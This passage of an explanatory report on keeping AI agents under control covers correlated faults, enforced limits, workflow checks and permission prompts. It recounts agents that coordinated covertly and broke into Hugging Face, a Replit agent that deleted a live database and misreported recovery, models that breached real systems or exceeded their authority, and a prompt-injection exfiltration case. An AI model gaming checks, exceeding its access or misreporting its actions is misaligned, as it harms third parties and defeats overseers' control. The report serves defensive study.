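Even a loss of $180,000 is not a catastrophe. For that, each action would have to do far more harm, as it might if an agent had access to a power grid, or the total harm would have to cross a threshold at which something breaks. If the firm has $100,000 in reserve, for example, it runs out of money after about 33 hours, and stopping the agents in the fortieth hour is too late to save it. Sahoo describes the same pattern in military operations, where small steps, each authorised, can add up to a commitment that nobody can reverse.

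The formula also shows that fast detection is useless when a single action is enough to cause the disaster. The harm is complete before there is anything to detect, so only a limit or a refusal beforehand can prevent it.

### One error in many copies

A hundred agents may run on one model with the same instructions, so whatever misleads one of them is likely to mislead the rest. A hundred employees are less exposed to this because they make different mistakes and catch some of each other's. A flaw the agents share can go unnoticed until something triggers it in all of them at once, such as a change in how a popular website displays prices.

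Suppose each of the 200 agents has a 1% chance of going wrong on a given day. If the faults are independent, about two agents go wrong on an average day, and ten or more do so less than once in 10,000 days. If all 200 share a single fault that appears on 1% of days, the average is still two a day, but no agent fails on about 99 days in 100, and all 200 fail on the other one. An operator who looks only at the average error rate can't tell these situations apart, yet a firm, a market or a hospital that can cope with two failures a day for years may not survive 200 at once.

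Copying also makes repairs easier, since one correction to the model or its instructions fixes every agent. But someone first has to notice that the agents share a fault, which is hard when they belong to many firms and each firm sees only its own.

### Faults that spread from agent to agent

A fault can spread from one agent to others that didn't start with it. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that one agent's hallucination can cascade through a chain of services that trust one another. For example, one agent might report a false price. A second might accept it because it comes from a regular partner, and a third might take the second agent's purchase as evidence that the price is right, so the false price looks better supported at each step.

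Sahoo describes a cascade in which an operator loses control of a whole group of agents, even though each agent's response makes sense locally. One agent starts to behave oddly, and its peers respond defensively and become harder to correct. This makes them look odd to other agents, which respond in turn. Neither paper measures how often such cascades happen, but automated traders without language models reacted to one another in a similar way in the stock market crash of May 2010.

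When a fault spreads between agents, the share of their actions that are harmful rises with time, so delay does more damage. Suppose one faulty agent makes one bad $500 order an hour and passes its fault to one other agent each hour, and every affected agent does the same. The number of faulty agents then doubles hourly. After two hours they have made 3 bad orders, worth $1,500. After seven hours they have made 127, worth $63,500. If the fault had not spread, the original agent's bad orders would have totaled $3,500 by then. Intervening after seven hours instead of two therefore multiplies the harm by about 42 if the fault spreads and by 3.5 if it doesn't.

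### The attack on Hugging Face

The best documented case of all these mechanisms is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two main accounts are OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reconstructs what the agents did from their messages and records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

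OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a program and return a piece of data as proof. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI switched off some safeguards and ran the tests in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. From 7 July it launched at least tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of those later involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

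Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the 898 before. Agents with hopeless tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some found they could leave messages for one another on a service meant only to supply software packages. OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

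The agents soon worked out how to produce the required data without solving their tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would examine how they had obtained the data and fail them for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Agents already on the board passed the mistaken belief on to newcomers, and hundreds of agents tried to fool or alter the supposed scorer. Some thought that Hugging Face might hold information about it.

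On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face accounts that people had left exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server. The share of agents on the board taking part in the effort against Hugging Face then rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents joined in all. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the activity was unethical and outside their task, but gave the research's usefulness to the group as a reason to continue. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an automated analysis classified 97 as interested in the scorer and only 25 as following another agent's assignment.

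The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

What people knew, and what they did about it, matters more for the question of control.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents were doing | What people saw and did |
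|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training | An internal OpenAI team observed both |
| 27 June | Using the package service as a message board during ExploitGym | After an alert, OpenAI's staff traced the activity to the evaluation, and those on call advised that they need not stop it |
| 4–7 July | Overloading the service until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken over the service, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations |
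| 11–13 July | Attacking Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access, without knowing whose agents they were |
| 16–17 July | Still running evaluations at OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
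| 20 July | Shut out of the evaluation | OpenAI compared credentials with Hugging Face and identified its own agents as the likely attackers |

The attack did harm for days before anyone detected it. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the victim's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between early on 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. That averages about 163 actions an hour, less than 3% of the rate of the 200 purchasing agents. In terms of the harm formula, the attack was serious because of what each action could reach and how long the operator took to react, and much less because of its speed.

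Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack and led staff to the right evaluation. In STAMP's terms, the sensor worked, and so did the means of stopping the agents once somebody used it, but the controller misunderstood the situation. According to OpenAI, the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response when the service failed in early July.

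OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, in which software reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's assessment of its own system, made in hindsight. An earlier alert would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run, which the staff on call in June did not do.

The evidence for copied errors is strong. Nearly all the agents ran on one model, and the 22% of tasks that no model had solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. When agents running on this model got stuck in similar ways, they often turned to the same improper solution.

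Contagion is harder to isolate, because near-identical agents given the same news might react alike without any further influence on one another. The surge in participation after one agent's success and the mistaken belief about the scorer both look like contagion, but they could have arisen this way. The record doesn't show whether a mix of agents from different developers would have joined as readily.

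There are also reasons for caution about the details of the agents' conduct. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period, agreed on the questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model was one of the two involved in the attack, and they often found its analysis unreliable.

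The incident led to no deaths or lasting damage to a critical service, and people regained control within days, so it was not a catastrophe and does not meet the strict definition of loss of control. It does meet the engineering definition, because the agents had left the bounds OpenAI set for them. It also happened during a hacking evaluation, with reduced safeguards and tasks that nobody could solve as intended. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its products, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some preliminary experiments. An office purchasing agent is therefore very different from the agents in this case.

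However, the limited damage is weak evidence that human control works. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. They think an unexpected outside process probably ended those runs, but they did not check the ends of the records to confirm this. Activity had already dropped sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". That is a judgement about what more capable agents might do, and the incident alone can't show whether it is right.

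### Decisions that people can no longer take back

People could also lose control gradually, without a sudden attack to alert them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to catastrophe in which no agent has to break a rule. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them directly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they can't ignore them for long. If AI systems come to do most of that work, institutions will no longer need people in this way, and people's direct influence may weaken too.

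A firm might hand a decision to an agent because the agent is cheaper or better at it. The employees who used to make that decision would move on, and nobody would train successors. Rivals would adopt agents to keep up, and suppliers would reorganise around the speed of agents, so a firm that returned to human decisions would be at a disadvantage. The same could happen in public administration. A government that draws its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens whose wages it no longer taxes. Increasingly wealthy companies could influence the rules that might have slowed the change, and people whose work nobody needs would have little bargaining power.

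In the first year, the purchasing firm has ten human buyers who might be able to take over if the agents stop. By the fifth year two are left, and most suppliers accept orders only from other agents. The supervisor still has the right to stop the agents, and the stop button still works, but pressing it would leave the firm without parts within days. If banks, utilities and ministries were all in this position, it would meet the definition of loss of control, because regaining control would be very costly.

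This loss of control is passive and accumulative. The harm formula is of little use here because there may be no single harmful action to count and no clear moment from which to measure the delay. Each handover may also benefit the person who makes it. Monitoring for misbehaving agents would find nothing, so an operator would have to check whether people could still do the work, for example by switching the agents off for a day.

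Kulveit and colleagues make a theoretical argument about incentives, without measurements from a society that has gone through the whole process. Their conclusion depends on AI becoming able to replace people in nearly all the work that gives people influence. If people keep an essential part of that work, they also keep some bargaining power. Operators can still affect how reversible the handovers are, for example by keeping enough trained buyers to run the firm without its agents.

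### Reasons to doubt a catastrophe

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against predictions of catastrophe. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly even when technology advances quickly. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world, since a highly capable system without access to anything important can do little damage. They argue that a system will have to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone gives it such access, and that if it misunderstands instructions badly enough to cause a disaster, the problem would show up early in that work.

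They add that people can stay in control without solving alignment. Engineers already know how to restrict access, monitor systems and build in fail-safes, and firms have a commercial reason to use these methods because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth buying.

The attack on Hugging Face supports part of this. It shows that ordinary defences can cope with agents, but that they need preparation. The company noticed the intrusion with its own monitoring, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers, much as it might have done after an attack by people. Hugging Face says that AI models helped it analyse the attackers' actions in hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to run a freely available model on its own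 machines.

Other parts of the case fit less well. Narayanan and Kapoor's trial period applies to powers that an operator grants, but Hugging Face granted these agents nothing. They gained access through credentials they had found. The incident also happened during the trial period. A developer has to run a model to learn whether it is reliable, so testing carries some of the risk it is supposed to remove. The commercial incentive is weak where outsiders bear most of the loss, and here the victim was another company.

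Another doubt is whether a break-in would lead to catastrophe. To kill large numbers of people, agents would still have to complete many more steps, such as finding a dangerous system, reaching it, understanding it, causing lasting damage and avoiding interruption throughout. If each of these five steps has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000. This is a good reason to distrust scenarios that go from a stolen password to extinction without explaining the steps in between.

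Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each 10% is the chance of passing a stage after succeeding at the earlier ones. If there is instead a 10% chance that agents are capable enough to pass all five stages, and they otherwise fail at the first, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The true chance could be anywhere between these figures, or below them. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe is about how far one general ability, such as planning or attacking software, would get a system through stages that now stop most human attackers. The Hugging Face case offers some evidence that the same agents can pass several technical stages in a few days, but no evidence about the stages that involve physical systems or sustained resistance from people.

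Narayanan and Kapoor also expect work to be divided differently than Kulveit and colleagues fear. They think a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI by setting its tasks, checking its work and intervening when it goes wrong. In their view, the people who do this remain necessary and therefore keep their influence. The reply is that such a job protects people only if they can change the outcome, and an employee who approves whatever an agent decides has already given up control of those decisions.

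People who disagree about the future of AI disagree less about what to do now. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many of the controls that people worried about catastrophe also want. They object mainly to policies that would keep advanced AI in a few hands, which they think would make society more fragile. An operator doesn't have to decide who is right about extinction before restricting an agent's access or shortening the time it takes to stop one. A small chance of a very large loss can justify a precaution that takes little effort, but it gives less support to one that takes a lot, such as having a person watch every agent.

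## Setting limits before an agent acts

A limit that an operator sets in advance works without anyone watching the agent. It can block a payment at 3 a.m., and checking 200 agents against it takes little more effort than checking one. The operator has to make the limits strict enough to be effective, and something other than the model has to enforce them.

### Kinds of limit

Under least privilege, an agent that buys chairs can read suppliers' catalogues and place orders, but it can't open the payroll or the customer database, or add a new supplier. This limit works even if nobody predicts what will go wrong. If the agent misreads a price, invents one or follows a malicious instruction on a web page, it still can't open those records or add a supplier.

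Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent has access. A credential is a password, key or digital token that a service uses to recognise the agent. Many credentials work until somebody cancels them, but a short-lived one expires after a set time, such as an hour, or at the end of the task. If the purchasing agents' credentials had expired when the office closed on Friday, and only a person could have renewed them, the losses from the misread price list would have stopped that evening even if nobody had noticed the fault.

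Caps limit how much an agent can spend, or how many actions it can take, in a given period. The firm needs a cap for each agent and a shared cap, enforced at a point that all the agents' payments pass through. With a shared cap of $20,000 per weekend, the misread price list would cost the firm at most $20,000 instead of $180,000, as long as no bad order loses more than its price.

An isolated test environment is a copy of a system where an agent's mistakes affect nothing outside it. On the internet, a list of allowed sites limits where an agent can go, and network software blocks every other address. A list of forbidden sites would protect only against dangers that somebody had thought of. If an allowed list is incomplete, the agent may be unable to reach a good supplier's site, but this is safer than letting it reach a dangerous one. Allowed sites are not necessarily trustworthy, and an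 agent can still read false or malicious text on them.

Operators can also separate the rights to read, draft and commit. An agent reads when it looks something up, drafts when it prepares an order, email or program that has no effect yet, and commits when it sends, publishes or deletes something or makes a payment. Most irreversible actions are commitments, but an agent spends most of its time reading and drafting, so it can still do much of the work without the right to commit. Reading can also do harm, because an agent that reads private messages intrudes on somebody's privacy.

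### One order and its limits

Suppose an employee asks a purchasing agent for forty desk chairs, and the agent finds some at $110 each, or $4,400 in all.

| What the agent does | Limit | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the task | A credential for this order only, valid for two hours | The firm's credential service |
| Reads suppliers' pages | Ten permitted suppliers | Network software |
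| Compares chairs | Choose only chairs with a five-year guarantee | Nothing; it is an instruction |
| Writes to a seller | Do not reveal the budget | Nothing; it is an instruction |
| Drafts the order | The agent can save a draft but not send it | The purchasing system |
| Requests payment | $5,000 a day, and a manager's approval | The payment service |

The firm can tell an enforced limit from an instruction by asking what would happen if the model made a forbidden request anyway. If text on a seller's page led the model to request a $9,000 order, the payment service would refuse it, however persuasive the text was. If the text led the model to mention the budget in a message, the message would go out, because writing to sellers is allowed. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, call a rule in the prompt only a request to the model, and point out that an attacker's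 words may end up in the same text as the rule.

Software can enforce some instructions as limits. The firm could store the budget only in the payment service, not in the prompt, so that the agent could not reveal it. The purchasing system could reject any draft without a five-year guarantee in the relevant field. Credentials can also be kept from the model. Gu and Zhu recommend a broker, a trusted program that alone holds the credentials and uses them only for requests that have passed the checks. But a program cannot easily enforce "choose comfortable chairs". Instructions are best kept for matters of judgement like this, where a mistake does little harm.

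### The deletion at Replit

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a software agent from Replit, which provides a platform for building programs. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to live systems.

Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts and the agent's answers to his questions. The agent said it had panicked, but its answers are weak evidence of the cause, since a model can give a plausible but inaccurate explanation. It also wrote that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin then recovered it himself. However, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, the one in live use.

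The freeze was only an instruction. The agent still had access to the live database, and no software blocked its command. Replit's main remedy was to remove that access. In a post that NDTV reproduces, Masad said the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically, "to prevent this categorically". An agent that ignored a freeze in the same way would then delete only test data. Replit also improved its system for restoring data and worked on a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss and draft changes but can't make them.

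"Categorically" is accurate only if the agent has no other route to the live data. Somebody also has to move finished work from development to the live system, and a bad change can still get through then. But a person or program can check that one transfer much more easily than every command the agent ran during development.

### When the enforced limit is missing

An operator may believe that a limit is in force when it isn't. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations while being tested on their hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told in their prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the test environments had left the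 machines online. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which the internet access had led to a breach.

Here the sentence in the prompt did harm, because a model told to attack a simulated network, and falsely assured that nothing else is reachable, has some reason to treat every system it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic reports that its models mostly did so. One model continued even after recognising that its target was real, while another stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases, which were not a controlled comparison. Its account of the runs is the only one, and it was discussing an independent review with METR.

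The earliest breaches dated from April, but nobody found them until Anthropic searched its records in late July, after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

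The purchasing firm can easily test the agent's limits before giving it any work. An engineer can use the agent's account to try to open a site that isn't on the list, place an order above the cap and make a payment without approval, and confirm that all three attempts fail. The engineer has to repeat the test whenever somebody changes the setup, since an update may remove a limit that used to work.

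### Models that exceed their authority

How well a model follows limits that exist only as written instructions can change from one version to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends reports in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* that the model could carry on with a task without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Both articles draw on a Wall Street Journal report.

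OpenAI had described the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. By the company's tests, this behaviour improved with one model and got worse with the next. An operator who relies on instructions has to retest them with each new model, while a cap in the payment service stays the same whichever model requests the payment.

Rai also reports that in some tests GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. An operator can get a more reliable account from the programs that enforce the limits, if those programs record every request they allow or refuse.

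### When users write the rules

Users of personal agents often have to choose the limits themselves. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people without a professional software background do this. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond anything the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

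One group approved or denied every action as it came up. In another, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The last group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. All other actions ran automatically.

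Yan received 121 complete submissions and excluded eight based on how long people took and how they answered the survey, using criteria set before the study.

| | Approved every action | Automated reviewer | Wrote rules beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The study first assigned people to the three groups at random. In that initial sample of 94 people, after exclusions, those who wrote rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). Only 16 people had written rules, so Yan recruited more for that group alone. In the full sample of 113, the difference was 20.1 points (8.1 to 32.1). This estimate is more precise, but the 19 people added later were not randomly assigned. They can't have created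 the gap, since it was already there in the initial sample. Rule-writers blocked 14.5 points less overreach than the group with the automated reviewer (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The rules performed badly mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules led to prompts for 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions, and participants approved 133 of those. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules stopped 31 but also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

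Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information, while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know when they wrote the rule that both actions would be overreach, and keeping the decision open may have seemed prudent. "Ask" puts the decision off until a prompt appears, so it is not a limit in the sense used in this section.

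When prompted, the rule-writers approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. The reason for the gap is unclear from the study, partly because the rule-writers saw only the actions their own rules had passed on to them. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, which suggests that feeling in control is a poor guide to how much protection a design gives.

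The experiment was a short simulation with no real money at stake, and its four categories were coarse. It also compared whole designs, so it can't isolate the effect of writing rules. Nor does it show that advance limits are weaker than approval in general, because most of these users' rules, unlike a company's spending cap, didn't give a definite answer.

Another weakness of plain-language rules is that something has to translate "never delete anything" into a decision about a particular tool. In Yan's working prototype, a language model does this. When Yan simulated "never" rules on a deliberately difficult set of 120 tools, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The experiment itself avoided this problem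 because Yan had categorized each action by hand. In real use, a rule that a model has to interpret is only partly independent of that model, and Yan considers the prototype too unreliable to be a security boundary by itself.

### Why rules end up too broad

Software developers who use agents tend to make the opposite mistake and allow too much. Claude Code lets users write rules that allow certain commands without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, typed instructions that control a computer. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python.

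An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule that allows every Python command also allows a Python program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. Anthropic treats such rules as essentially the same as allowing everything. It is unclear from the announcement whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removed the limit; if they are shares of those with a rule, nearly a quarter of all active users did. Anthropic published the figures when it made an automated reviewer the default for many users, so they also support the case for its product.

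A user might let an agent run every Python command because it keeps asking to run a harmless test. A rule allowing only that exact command would stop the prompts until the agent changed a file name, while the broader rule stops them permanently. The user notices each interruption from a narrow rule immediately, but a broad rule appears to work well until something goes wrong. People also turn permission checks off to avoid these interruptions. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive sessions begin in a mode that bypasses them.

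This could also explain why Yan's participants rarely chose "allow". They wrote their rules before seeing any prompts, for a session of about 11 minutes, while a developer may have dealt with dozens of prompts that day. The two groups differ in many other ways, though, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Better tools could make narrow rules easier to write. Yan suggests that after a user has approved several messages to the same person, the program could offer a rule for that recipient alone and keep asking about new recipients. A firm can also have someone other than the person being interrupted set the limits. If the finance department sets the spending cap, an employee in a hurry to buy chairs can't raise it. In its automated mode, Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to let any program run.

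### Enforcing the order of actions

Most of the limits above apply to one action at a time. An agent can still make mistakes by taking permitted actions in the wrong order, such as paying before a manager has approved, or by paying twice on one approval. To prevent these mistakes, the software needs a record of what has already happened. Gu and Zhu propose keeping it in a Petri net, a kind of diagram engineers use to model multi-step processes.

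A Petri net contains places that hold marks, and transitions that remove marks from some places and add them to others. In a purchasing version, each approval by a manager would add a mark to a place for unspent approvals, and each payment would remove one. A payment can happen only if there is a mark to remove. At any moment,

unspent approvals = approvals at the start + approvals given − payments made ≥ 0.

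If there were no approvals at the start, there can never be more payments than approvals. Suppose the manager approves one order and the agent requests payment twice. The first payment uses up the approval mark, so the software refuses the second request, whatever reason the agent gives. A note that the order "is approved" would offer less protection, because the agent could use it repeatedly. The mark can also include a digital fingerprint of the order, so that an approval for forty chairs does not cover four hundred.

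For each request, the software identifies the action, checks details such as whether the supplier is on the list, looks for the necessary marks, and uses a component called the supervisor to check whether the action could lead to a forbidden state. The supervisor is necessary because the software can't prevent some events, such as a human decision or a sudden emergency, so the software has to block any action if one of those events could then lead to a forbidden state.

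Gu and Zhu apply this to an agent that releases software, where the forbidden outcome is a release going live during an emergency freeze. If a release goes live automatically once started, a freeze may begin too late to stop it, so no safe supervisor can allow any release. Splitting the release into a start and a separate publishing step solves the problem, because the supervisor can still block publishing. The same reasoning supports separating drafting from committing. If an order is final as soon as the agent sends it, the firm can't react to news about the supplier that arrives a minute later, but it can if the order needs a separate confirmation.

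In a simulation, the system allowed no unapproved releases, even when half of the steps might contain a malicious request to release immediately. Without the system, about 15% of runs ended in an unapproved release even when there were no malicious requests, because the simulated agent sometimes acted too early. A filter for malicious requests did no better in that case, since there were none to find. The result shows that the rules hold when an agent misbehaves. Because the simulated agent was a fixed script, the result doesn't show how often a real model would misbehave or how it would respond to a refusal.

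The system also can't catch a harmful action that follows the rules. If the manager approves an order from a fraudulent supplier on the list, the approval is valid and the payment goes through. An agent can leak a secret in a message it has permission to send. Gu and Zhu rely on a separate check, which they do not analyse, and on steps such as human review to assess the content of a request.

The proof of safety also rests on assumptions about the surrounding system. The record must start out correct, with no approval listed that nobody gave. The software must identify each request correctly, so that it doesn't treat the deletion of a live database as the deletion of a test copy. Somebody must have listed every forbidden outcome. The agent must have no route around the checks, and every relevant outside event must reach the software in time. Replit's agent and Anthropic's test machines both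 had routes that should not have existed, and a Petri net would not have closed them. A Petri net also suits work with a known sequence of steps, such as a purchase or a software release, much better than open-ended research, for which nobody can draw the diagram in advance.

### Tight limits and useful agents

Every limit that stops bad actions can also stop good ones. Suppose the purchasing firm places 100 orders a day, of which 90 cost less than $1,000, nine cost between $1,000 and $5,000, and one costs more. If agents can place orders of up to $1,000 on their own, the firm loses at most $1,000 on a bad order, but ten orders a day have to wait for a person. With a limit of $5,000, only one order waits, but the firm can lose up to $5,000 on a bad order. To choose sensibly, the firm needs to know how often the larger orders go wrong and what a person's time is worth.

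Stricter limits can sometimes hinder an agent less, however. A refused agent may try again, and each attempt takes time and computing power. In the software release example, the agent has to run tests and a security scan, in either order, before the release. Gu and Zhu suppose that it tends to request the release too early if it has finished the tests but not the scan. If the chance of such a request at each attempt is above 43/60, or about 72%, the agent meets fewer refusals overall when a stricter rule makes it run the scan first. At 90%, the rule reduces the extra refusals from about 4.4 to 1.2 per run. These figures depend on an invented pattern of behaviour, but an operator could look for similar patterns in the record of refused requests.

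It is harder to train a model to respect limits without making it give up too easily. Digital Trends reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but worse at staying within its authority. Jain described the balance between the two as difficult to find. An agent has to work past some obstacles to be useful, but if it never stops, it will sometimes push past one that somebody put there on purpose.

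Enforced limits make this balance less critical, because a persistent agent can't exceed the cap however long it tries. But it may try every route still open, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they faced tasks they couldn't solve, so gaps in the limits matter more when an agent is more persistent. Giving the agent an acceptable way to fail also helps. In Gu and Zhu's model, a task counts as finished if the agent stops without acting or hands the work to a person. The purchasing agent could return the request to the employee with a note that no permitted supplier has forty chairs within the budget.

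## Approving actions one by one

An order of forty chairs for an office of twelve people may fall within an agent's spending cap, but a manager who sees the order before payment can judge whether the office needs them. Operators therefore let agents take some actions only after a person has agreed, usually by answering a permission prompt. How much this protects against mistakes depends on what information the prompts include and whether people keep reading them.

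### From proposal to execution

A permission prompt interrupts the agent's loop after the model requests a tool call and before the call runs. When the purchasing agent tries to pay $4,400 for the chairs, five things happen.

1. The model produces a request to pay a certain amount into a certain account.
2. The harness compares the request with the operator's rules, which may allow it, forbid it or require a person's decision.
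3. If a person has to decide, the harness pauses and displays the request, often with a short description of its purpose.
4. The manager allows the payment once, allows this and all similar payments, or refuses.
5. After an approval, the harness makes the payment and adds the result to the model's prompt. After a refusal it adds the refusal, and the model may propose something else.

If the model wrote the description in step 3, it may have left out what matters. If the account number changes after the manager reads it, the approval covers a payment nobody reviewed, so the harness must either carry out exactly what it displayed or ask again. Allowing "all similar payments" creates a lasting rule that has the dangers of any broad rule.

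To decide well, the manager needs to know the exact amount, the recipient, and whether anyone could get the money back. The manager also needs to know what the employee asked for, because an agent can use a permitted tool for something nobody wanted. Earlier steps may matter too, and a prompt that describes only the next action leaves them out.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer who sees only this request can't tell that the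 file contains the invoice rows the user wanted to withhold.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Other requests are plainly dangerous, and a reviewer only has to notice the danger. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of how often people notice. It hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts as they worked. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

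The testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers' overall rate is far below the 55% at which consulting a reviewer became worthwhile in the earlier example of a risky order.

With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The greater uncertainty is whether the testers behaved like ordinary users. They had no project of their own to protect, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Developers working on their own code might check more carefully. But people who know someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual. Anthropic also ran the study and published it in the same announcement as its figures on users' permission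 rules, so the same commercial interest applies.

The decline during a session needs more caution than the overall rate. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers the 5% is based on, or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If the people who click fastest also get through the most prompts, part of the decline may come from differences between testers rather than from the effect of seeing fifty prompts.

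People did much better in Yan's experiment. Those who decided on each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, even though it was much less obviously dangerous than the command planted in Anthropic's test. This may be because more than a third of the requests in Yan's experiment were overreach, so people came to expect it, while Anthropic's testers met only one planted command in a whole session. The studies differ in too many ways to establish this, but ordinary use is closer to Anthropic's setting, because most requests are harmless.

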